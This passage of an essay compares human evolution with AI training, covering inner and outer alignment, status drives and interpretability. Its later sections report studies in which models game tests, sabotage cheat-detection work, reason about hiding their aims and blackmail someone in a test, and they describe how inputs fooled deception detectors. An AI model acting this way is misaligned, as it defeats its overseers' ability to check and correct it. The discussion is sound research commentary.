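Byrnes thinks that people inherit a different motive, a drive to feel liked or admired, especially by people they admire themselves. He gives three main reasons. First, the drive would have been useful, because people help and defer to those they admire. Second, it seems to be innate, since it appears in every culture but varies in strength among people who grew up in similar surroundings. He argues that if wanting status were just a good idea that everybody learns, everybody in the same surroundings should have learned it. Third, groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control other social behaviour, so a similar group could control this drive.

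The second reason is the weakest. People from the same town have different parents, friends and early successes, so they could easily learn to care about status to different degrees. Admired people also get more help everywhere, so people everywhere could learn to want admiration. The third reason shows only that such a circuit is possible. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes calls the cell groups behind his proposed social rewards hypothetical.

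Explaining what triggers a drive for status is as hard as it was for power. In Byrnes's example, an acquaintance makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid. No genome could encode a detector for that remark. Byrnes proposes the same mechanism he uses to explain sympathy, in which an inherited circuit responds to brief signals about what another person is feeling. That makes the drive possible in principle, but no experiment has found the circuit.

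He now calls the motive "Approval Reward" and distinguishes it from a desire to dominate. In a comment on the same essay, he suggests that sociopaths have very little Approval Reward but may still have a strong drive for dominance. A wish for approval should normally restrain a ruler, since people don't admire someone who robs them, but it could still corrupt a ruler surrounded by flatterers. A comment on Yudkowsky's argument describes rulers who come up with random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men say so. An ordinary liking for praise and a staff afraid to withhold it would be enough to corrupt such a ruler, without a circuit for detecting power.

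### Incentives, accountability and selection

Three other explanations of corruption need no special circuit either. Power may increase what a person can gain by cheating, reduce the chance of punishment, or go mainly to people who were already willing to cheat.

There is good evidence that accountability reduces misconduct by officials. United Nations diplomats in New York could once ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from more corrupt countries had more unpaid tickets, which suggests that norms from home affect behaviour even without enforcement. When the city gained the right to remove diplomatic number plates in 2002, violations fell by about 98%. In Brazil, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used government audits of towns chosen by lottery and found that mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than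 those who couldn't. In these cases misconduct responded to incentives, unlike the reflex that forces people to breathe after holding their breath.

Selection is harder to measure. acotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that it explains more than corruption by power does, and gives the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, who seemed to be the same person before and after he got rich. A reader's comment shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of people would abuse power and that they are *k* times as likely as others to get it. Their share of the powerful is then

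0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9)

which is 31% if *k* is 4 and 50% if *k* is 9. The reader adds that people don't know themselves perfectly. Someone who thinks he would probably use power well should be less sure of it once he has won, because winning is itself a bad sign.

Whether government jobs attract dishonest people depends on the institution. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) found that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where corruption is rare, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) found that honest students preferred public service. An inherited taste for power can't explain that difference by itself.

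Incentives, accountability and selection currently explain more of the evidence than an override does. In the laboratory experiments, people randomly given more power took more, so selection can't explain all of the evidence, but those experiments also changed the size of the prize or the harm to each victim. An inherited drive for status or approval is quite plausible and would help explain why people seek power.

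Bendahan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate these accounts better. A leader would keep the same options towards one follower while the experimenters gave the leader more followers and more choices elsewhere. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, power itself would have changed the leader, because the gain from that follower and the harm to them would be the same as before. To test Yudkowsky's version, researchers would also have to ask leaders before, during and after their time in power what a leader deserves. He predicts that people who sincerely opposed privileges would come to think they had earned them, even if they had been chosen by lottery. That result still wouldn't show that the change is inherited. To show this, researchers would need to find a cue that produces the change in people who have never held power or learned what it can bring.

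## What this implies for inner alignment in AI

Turner cared about overrides mainly because of AI. If evolution wired particular values into a brain that learns, AI developers might be able to copy the method. If it didn't, whatever makes most people care about each other must be simpler than a set of built-in values, and developers might copy that instead. Other writers are more pessimistic about alignment because evolution selected people for having children, yet people take contraceptive pills.

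### Outer and inner alignment

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour by hand. They choose an objective, such as a score for correct answers, and a training process adjusts the network until it scores well. The objective may fail to capture what the developers want, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls the problem of matching the two outer alignment. The network may also come to pursue something other than the objective, and the paper calls the problem of matching the network's own goal to the objective inner alignment.

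"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines inner alignment only for networks that are optimizers, meaning that they search through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective they represent internally. The person who designed a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle was an optimizer, but the cap isn't, because it doesn't search for anything. Many people now use "inner alignment" more loosely, for whether any trained system ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on.

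Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things therefore earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either one. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the chair. The second agent is still good at getting through mazes, which makes this kind of failure dangerous in a powerful system.

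Developers can reduce the risk by varying the mazes. If 20 of 1,000 training mazes have a blue door and a red chair, the agent that likes red earns 980 instead of 1,000, and training will tend to correct it. But the developers have to think of including blue doors in advance.

Human evolution is the paper's example from outside computing. Selection corresponds to the training process, and its objective is roughly reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out responses that selection has tuned. Human brains also search for plans that serve goals other than spreading their genes. A couple who decide not to have children may do very well by their own objective but very badly by evolution's. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called this only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can happen. They didn't expect the analogy to survive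 close scrutiny, but later writers have relied on it much more heavily.

### Masturbation and birth control

Raemon remarked in passing that masturbation is an inner alignment failure of evolution and birth control is an outer one. This distinction is hard to derive from the definitions of inner and outer alignment.

Outer alignment is how well a training objective matches what its designers intended. Evolution doesn't intend anything, so if reproductive success is the training objective, outer alignment can't fail. Masturbation and birth control are then both inner alignment failures, because in both cases people pursue something other than reproduction.

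Alternatively, we could treat the brain's inherited rewards as the training objective and reproductive success as what a designer would have wanted. Both examples then become outer alignment failures. Sex is rewarding whether or not it can lead to pregnancy, so people who use contraception are still getting what the training objective specifies. An inner alignment failure would be turning down the reward itself, as when a monk keeps a vow of celibacy or someone refuses heroin because of how good it is supposed to feel.

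The two examples may not even be failures. In 2023 Matilda Brindle and colleagues compared primate species and found signs that masturbation in males may have evolved partly because it helps with fertilization and protects against infection. Birth control can also leave parents with more surviving children if they use it to space out births in hard times. Raemon's remark was a joke in brackets and shouldn't be given too much weight, but it shows that people can't sort human behaviour into inner and outer failures until they agree on what in evolution corresponds to training.

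### Two ways to match evolution to training

Evolution and AI training can be compared in two ways. In what could be called the evolution mapping, evolution is the training run and a living person is the finished system in use. In the lifetime mapping, one person's life is the training run, and the genome is the training set-up, like the network design, learning rule and reward that developers choose. Evolution then corresponds to AI researchers trying one set-up after another.

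| | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping |
|---|---|---|
| What training adjusts | The genome | The connections in one brain |
| What guides the adjustments | Reproductive success | Inherited rewards and errors of prediction |
| A person in a modern city | A trained system in new conditions | A new training run on new data |
| What contraception shows | A trained system can abandon its objective when conditions change | The rewards were for sex, not for children |
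| Prediction for AI | Its motives may differ from its training objective in ways that are hard to foresee | Its motives will follow its rewards and data fairly closely, including any mistakes in them |

Pope (2023) argues for the lifetime mapping in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. People who make this forecast often point to human history, in which human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

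Pope explains that growth by comparing two speeds. Suppose that a brain makes two learning updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time evolution takes to make one. For most animals, all of this learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture still builds up knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do. On this account, human abilities took off because culture removed a bottleneck that evolution had left in place, and brains didn't have to improve suddenly.

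Pope argues that the bottleneck doesn't exist in AI because developers already use most of their computing power to train one large network directly. To repeat evolution's result, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards weren't defined in terms of what they wanted, give it about a billion times as much learning as the process that designed it, and never intervene. Researchers have tried training on two levels, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer one, and later work performed about as well with almost no inner-level computation.

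Nobody knows what counts as a single update in a brain, so the figure of a billion is very rough. Even if it were a thousand times too high, the gap would still be enormous and the argument wouldn't change.

Pope makes a different argument about motives, that modern people are trained in the modern world. A woman in Tokyo has been learning in Tokyo since she was born, so comparing her with an ancestral forager means comparing two training runs on different data. People often make this comparison as if the ancestral environment were training and the modern world were deployment, but we can learn little from it about how one trained system will behave when its surroundings change.

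This point holds for most of the differences between modern and ancestral people, but it's less convincing for contraception, the usual example. The pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it. They wanted it because of motives that had formed before it existed. That is quite close to a trained system behaving differently in new conditions, even though people never stop learning.

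The lifetime mapping doesn't get rid of inner misalignment either. One commenter on the debate pointed out that people's values differ both from what would maximize their lifetime reward and from what would maximize their fitness, and expected AI to have both kinds of mismatch. Another reader asked whether Pope had changed his mind now that developers train models to reason at length before answering. Such a model does a lot of reasoning between weight updates, which makes its training look a little more like evolution's two levels.

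### Whether evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell, who proposed proxy matching, thinks the analogy should make people more hopeful. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. That is about right, since there are roughly 8 billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. If intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, Cannell would expect archaeologists to find traces of extinct intelligent species, such as ruined cities built by the ancestors of elephants. He adds that some people do consciously aim to have descendants, such as noble families obsessed with their bloodlines.

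His critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the species more numerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that a gene gives its carriers 5% more surviving children than non-carriers, but lowers everyone's number by 20% once the whole population carries it. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. A population that was steady beforehand then shrinks by 16% each generation (1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84).

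Cannell answered that selection also acts on groups and species, and that the exact measure doesn't matter. The AI disaster he compares with evolution is human extinction, which would score zero on any measure, and humans plainly haven't scored zero.

The critics are right about selection, and farming and medicine explain the size of the human population better than any desire to reproduce does. Cannell correctly notes that a partial mismatch is not a total failure, but the missing ruins he cites are weak evidence. As he acknowledges, a species that died out at this stage couldn't discuss it, so we would find ourselves in a surviving species however rare survival was. Reliable contraception has also been widely available for only about three generations, which is too short to tell how things will turn out.

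*The evolution argument sucks*, a 2026 reply, questions whether a stronger reproductive drive would have helped. Having surviving descendants depends on much besides wanting them, so people with a stronger drive might have left a smaller population in 2026. This is plausible, because someone who puts more effort into mating has less left for farming or for the children already born. The reply concedes that this point has little to do with AI. The point only removes one reason for calling human motives a mistake.

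### The evolution argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used evolution to think about minds since at least 2007. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why evolution had produced brains that would invent condoms, when a designer could have made creatures that cared only about fitness and had sex only to reproduce. He answered that selection can't plan ahead, so it could only accumulate many separate desires that had happened to work in the past.

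Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a warning about AI from human evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their argument in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. In his paraphrase, knowing how selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. For example, it would have been very hard to predict from the history of human selection that people would want ice cream or sex with contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are much more powerful, and that what they want almost certainly won't suit us.

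*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* recounts one of the book's main examples, sucralose. Selection favoured eating energy-rich food, but people evolved a taste for sweet things. Sweet food was usually energy-rich, until chemists found a substance that tastes sweet and provides no energy. The reviewer suspects that comparing this with AI obscures more than it reveals.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, adjusts every connection directly, so it is more like a person's learning than like evolution. What people learn is often predictable. Someone who grows up where everybody thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

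The example is fair, but most parents could give counterexamples, since the children of strict believers sometimes become atheists. It also concerns a belief that everyone around the child states openly, whereas an AI rewarded for passing a test isn't told what the reward is for.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems. Its online appendix presents cases such as a model that blackmailed someone in a test and a chatbot that became absurdly flattering as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are very human. That counts against the word "alien", but a powerful system with ordinary human vices could still do a lot of harm. They accept that flattery and cheating on tasks are real risks, and expect developers to fix such problems one version at a time.

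Another reply, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training to the work of an animal breeder, who decides which traits to keep. Boudry and Friederich make a similar comparison in *The Selfish Machine*, but they are answering a different argument, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who expects competition between AIs to favour selfish ones. They argue that the more an intelligent planner directs selection, the less it resembles natural selection, and that people who domesticate animals can select for docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision would be a grave danger.

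Selective breeding is a better comparison to AI training than wild evolution is, because developers, like breeders, choose what to reward. But breeders also get traits they didn't intend. Chickens bred to grow quickly are often lame, and the parent birds have such large appetites that farmers have to restrict their food.

Commenters have debated another difference between evolution and AI training. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't strengthen a wish for it. A language model has read a great deal about kindness, so training might be able to find that concept and strengthen the model's attachment to it. A critic replied that our ancestors certainly understood what grandchildren were, which are a good proxy for fitness. Yet the critic liked picturing two grandchildren more than none, and a hundred least of all. Having a concept evidently isn't enough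 for selection to turn it into the main goal.

The critic suggested that this is because planning takes time and intelligence, selection mostly modifies what already exists, and the route from a gene to a goal is long and complicated. The last reason is the most useful for comparing evolution with AI, because far fewer steps separate a network's weights from its concepts. The other reasons apply to AI training to some extent, so the critic expected that training to produce a collection of unreliable proxies too, though perhaps closer to the target than ours.

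### If people have no overrides

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner asked why people almost always care about others if, as he argued, the genome can't build a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about them. If general learning and fairly simple rewards are enough to produce this care, a developer may not need to write down human values or find them inside a network. Turner thought this would be enormous news for alignment.

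*Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* gives a different reason for hope. It calls the development of sexual desire an extremely impressive success because almost everyone comes to want sex, usually with a partner of the opposite sex, even though the desire appears only years after birth and evolution can't supervise individuals as they develop it.

The same examples support the worrying reading. In *What can fetish research tell us*, Scott Alexander describes how modern substitutes can satisfy the parts of sexual desire separately. Photographs provide attractive people, stories the emotions and sex toys the friction. He thinks it is at least plausible that this contributes to falling birth rates in rich countries. The desire was not faulty before these substitutes existed.

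In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares hopes everyone can agree that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. His more controversial claim is that the future wouldn't be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness. Human history could reassure Cannell, who asks whether anything like the original objective survives, but alarm Soares, who asks how much of it does.

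The evidence from animals and people fits each reading only in part. Inherited responses can attach to the right target very reliably, but only while the surroundings supply the usual cues. Goslings normally follow their mother, but in a laboratory they may follow a boot. When Taiwanese families raised unrelated children together to marry each other, many of the marriages suffered from an aversion that normally discourages incest. So the hopeful reading holds only if an AI system keeps meeting the kind of situation its rewards were suited to, which developers can't take for granted.

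If Byrnes is right, the human brain has hundreds or thousands of specialized training signals, and we don't know which ones people need to care about others. A developer who copied only the brain's general design, a large learning system with a few rewards, would then have no reason to expect the AI to care about others.

### Looking for a concept after training

Turner's premise, that developers can't write a program to count the trees an AI believes exist, applies only before training. After training, developers can run the network on any input and record the activity of every unit. A genome can't do that with a brain, although natural selection did act on a great many brains.

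A simple way to look for trees is to give the network some texts about trees and some about other things. Let *x* be the list of activities in one layer. The developers calculate

v = average *x* for trees − average *x* for other things

and then score any new text by multiplying its activities by the matching entries of *v* and adding the results. Suppose the layer has only two units, with average activities of (0.9, 0.2) for trees and (0.1, 0.4) for everything else. Then *v* is (0.8, −0.2). A text that produces (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.50, and one that produces (0.2, 0.5) scores 0.06, so the former is more likely to be about trees. This is much like the suggestion that a genome could find the tree neuron by carrying a few examples of trees, except that developers have plenty of examples and can apply them whenever they like.

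Researchers have used this method to find directions for much more abstract concepts than trees. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated process that starts from a written description of a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up. The process produces prompts that encourage or discourage the trait, and the difference in the network's activity between the two sets of prompts gives a direction for it. Adding more of that direction made the model show more of the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in several models that tracks how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. Limiting that movement could make the models safer.

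Turner's list of thoughts that a genome can't detect included whether something is real or fictional. In the system card for its AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported finding internal activity related to the idea that a situation was a test or otherwise artificial. When its researchers suppressed that activity, the model sometimes behaved worse. So developers can sometimes detect a concept of the kind Turner thought a genome couldn't. This can matter a great deal because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass the test and still behave badly in real use.

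In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of a language model's internal reasoning step by step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced this activity with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

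Finding a motive inside a model is harder than finding a concept such as Texas. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could do it. They trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score AI answers, such as an invented preference for chocolate in recipes, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and searching the training data helped them in addition to examining the network. A motive that arises by accident may leave no such evidence in the training data.

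Detectors are also imperfect, and that matters more when the thing they look for is rare. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one for deception that caught at least 95% of deceptive answers in their tests while raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. The formula for the gosling's mother detector applies here too. If one answer in 100,000 were deceptive, the share of alarms that were real would be

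0.95 × 0.00001 / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.1%

so people would have to check about a thousand alarms to find one deception.

Some popular tools have also worked less well than their makers hoped. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which people can label. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that detectors using these features did worse than a much simpler detector at recognizing new kinds of harmful requests. Pope had already questioned relying on such methods in 2023, because each new network design may need new tools.

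None of this quite gives Turner his tree counter. A score for "this text is about trees" doesn't count the trees that the AI believes exist, just as someone can think about unicorns without believing in any. Using a detector as a reward would also be risky, since training could favour a network that fools the detector. Luke Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that inputs alone can fool detectors. They found prompts that changed a model's internal activity but kept its harmful behaviour, and the share of harmful cases that some detectors caught fell from 100% to zero. Unlike the genome, developers can look inside the network, but they still need to know whether what they have found is the motive itself and whether it will stay where they found it.

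### A motive nobody specified

Turner also argued to Raemon that nobody who saw an AI seeking power would conclude that its designers had hardcoded it to value power. In 2022 the example was mostly hypothetical, but there are now experiments in which a trained model acquires a motive that its developers never specified.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks that Anthropic had used before and knew were open to such cheating. The training rewarded the model for passing the tests, so it learned to cheat.

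At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in half its answers about hiding its real aims behind an acceptable reply. It was also willing to cooperate with imaginary criminals. After ordinary safety training using conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks by itself.

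The cheating is a failure of outer alignment, since the reward went to programs that merely seemed to work. The sabotage is harder to classify. No reward had favoured it, so the lifetime mapping, which predicts that motives closely follow rewards, doesn't explain it alone. The researchers think it came from what the model had learned from human writing, where people who cheat often do other bad things too. Learning to cheat seems to have strengthened the whole character of a person who cheats, including the tendency to do other bad things.

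In one experiment, a model was told during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It cheated just as much, in over 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the meaning a model attaches to an action matters as well as the reward for it.

Both sides of the argument over evolution can use this result. Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that the developers didn't get what they trained for, and that the obvious fix worked only in the setting where they applied it. Barnett and colleagues can point out that the motives were recognizably human and that the researchers found an easy way to prevent most of the damage. The result makes it harder to treat cheating on tasks as a small, separate problem. But the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks where it would work, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how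 often.

In this model, a reward for something other than sabotage and a large store of learned concepts together produced a consistent pattern of behaviour. Nobody had built in an override for sabotage. Turner wanted people to consider this kind of explanation for human behaviour too, although this case doesn't show that human love or ambition arises the same way.

### Borrowing the brain's rewards

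Byrnes and Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay about Byrnes's model, think AI developers should study how the brain trains itself. Marblestone divides AI into network designs, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but know little about which training signals to use. The brain's signals evolved over a very long time, so neuroscience might help researchers choose signals for AI.

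Some animal rewards are much more sophisticated than a score at the end of a task. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so the reward depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, and it stops correcting itself and performs the song it has learned.

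In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes discusses a similar idea for AI, in which rewards depend on what the AI is thinking as well as what it does. He thinks human social instincts work this way, and that they may succeed partly because they change a person's desires only in certain situations. If every experience could reshape what someone wants, a kind person who occasionally profited from a lie might gradually become a liar.

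Computer scientists have imitated one piece of this approach. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that learns to recognize hands. Its only built-in cue for hands is a detector for one thing making another move. Since the mover is usually a hand, the detector labels enough examples for the system to learn what hands look like. The system can then learn to tell where people are looking, because people tend to look at what their hands are doing. So a designer can use a simple cue to attach a response to a learned concept, at least when the concept has a typical appearance.

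The proposal is still far from helping anyone build a safe AI. Nobody has found the circuits that make people kind, and finding them might take very large brain-mapping projects. Copying human social rewards into an AI would also copy human faults unless developers knew which signals to leave out. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct, because that instinct lets a helpless baby influence a far more capable adult. But mothers in eighteenth-century Paris had the instinct too, and most babies born there were still sent to wet nurses, so it does not guarantee that a mother will care for her baby herself.

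Marblestone himself raises the most important objection, which is that developers don't build language models the way Byrnes thinks evolution built brains. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, has no equivalent of the hypothalamus, and stops learning when training ends. Marblestone writes that if larger models of this kind are enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's account of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes expects that they won't be enough, and that researchers will end up building something more like a brain, which learns continually and plans with a model of the world.

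After a language model has learned to predict text, developers can also ask people or another model to rate its answers for kindness. These raters can already recognize kindness, so developers don't have to start from cues such as a smell or a moving shape, as evolution did. But the ratings are only a proxy, and a model can learn to get high ratings instead of being kind, just as the model in the auditing experiment learned to put chocolate in its recipes.
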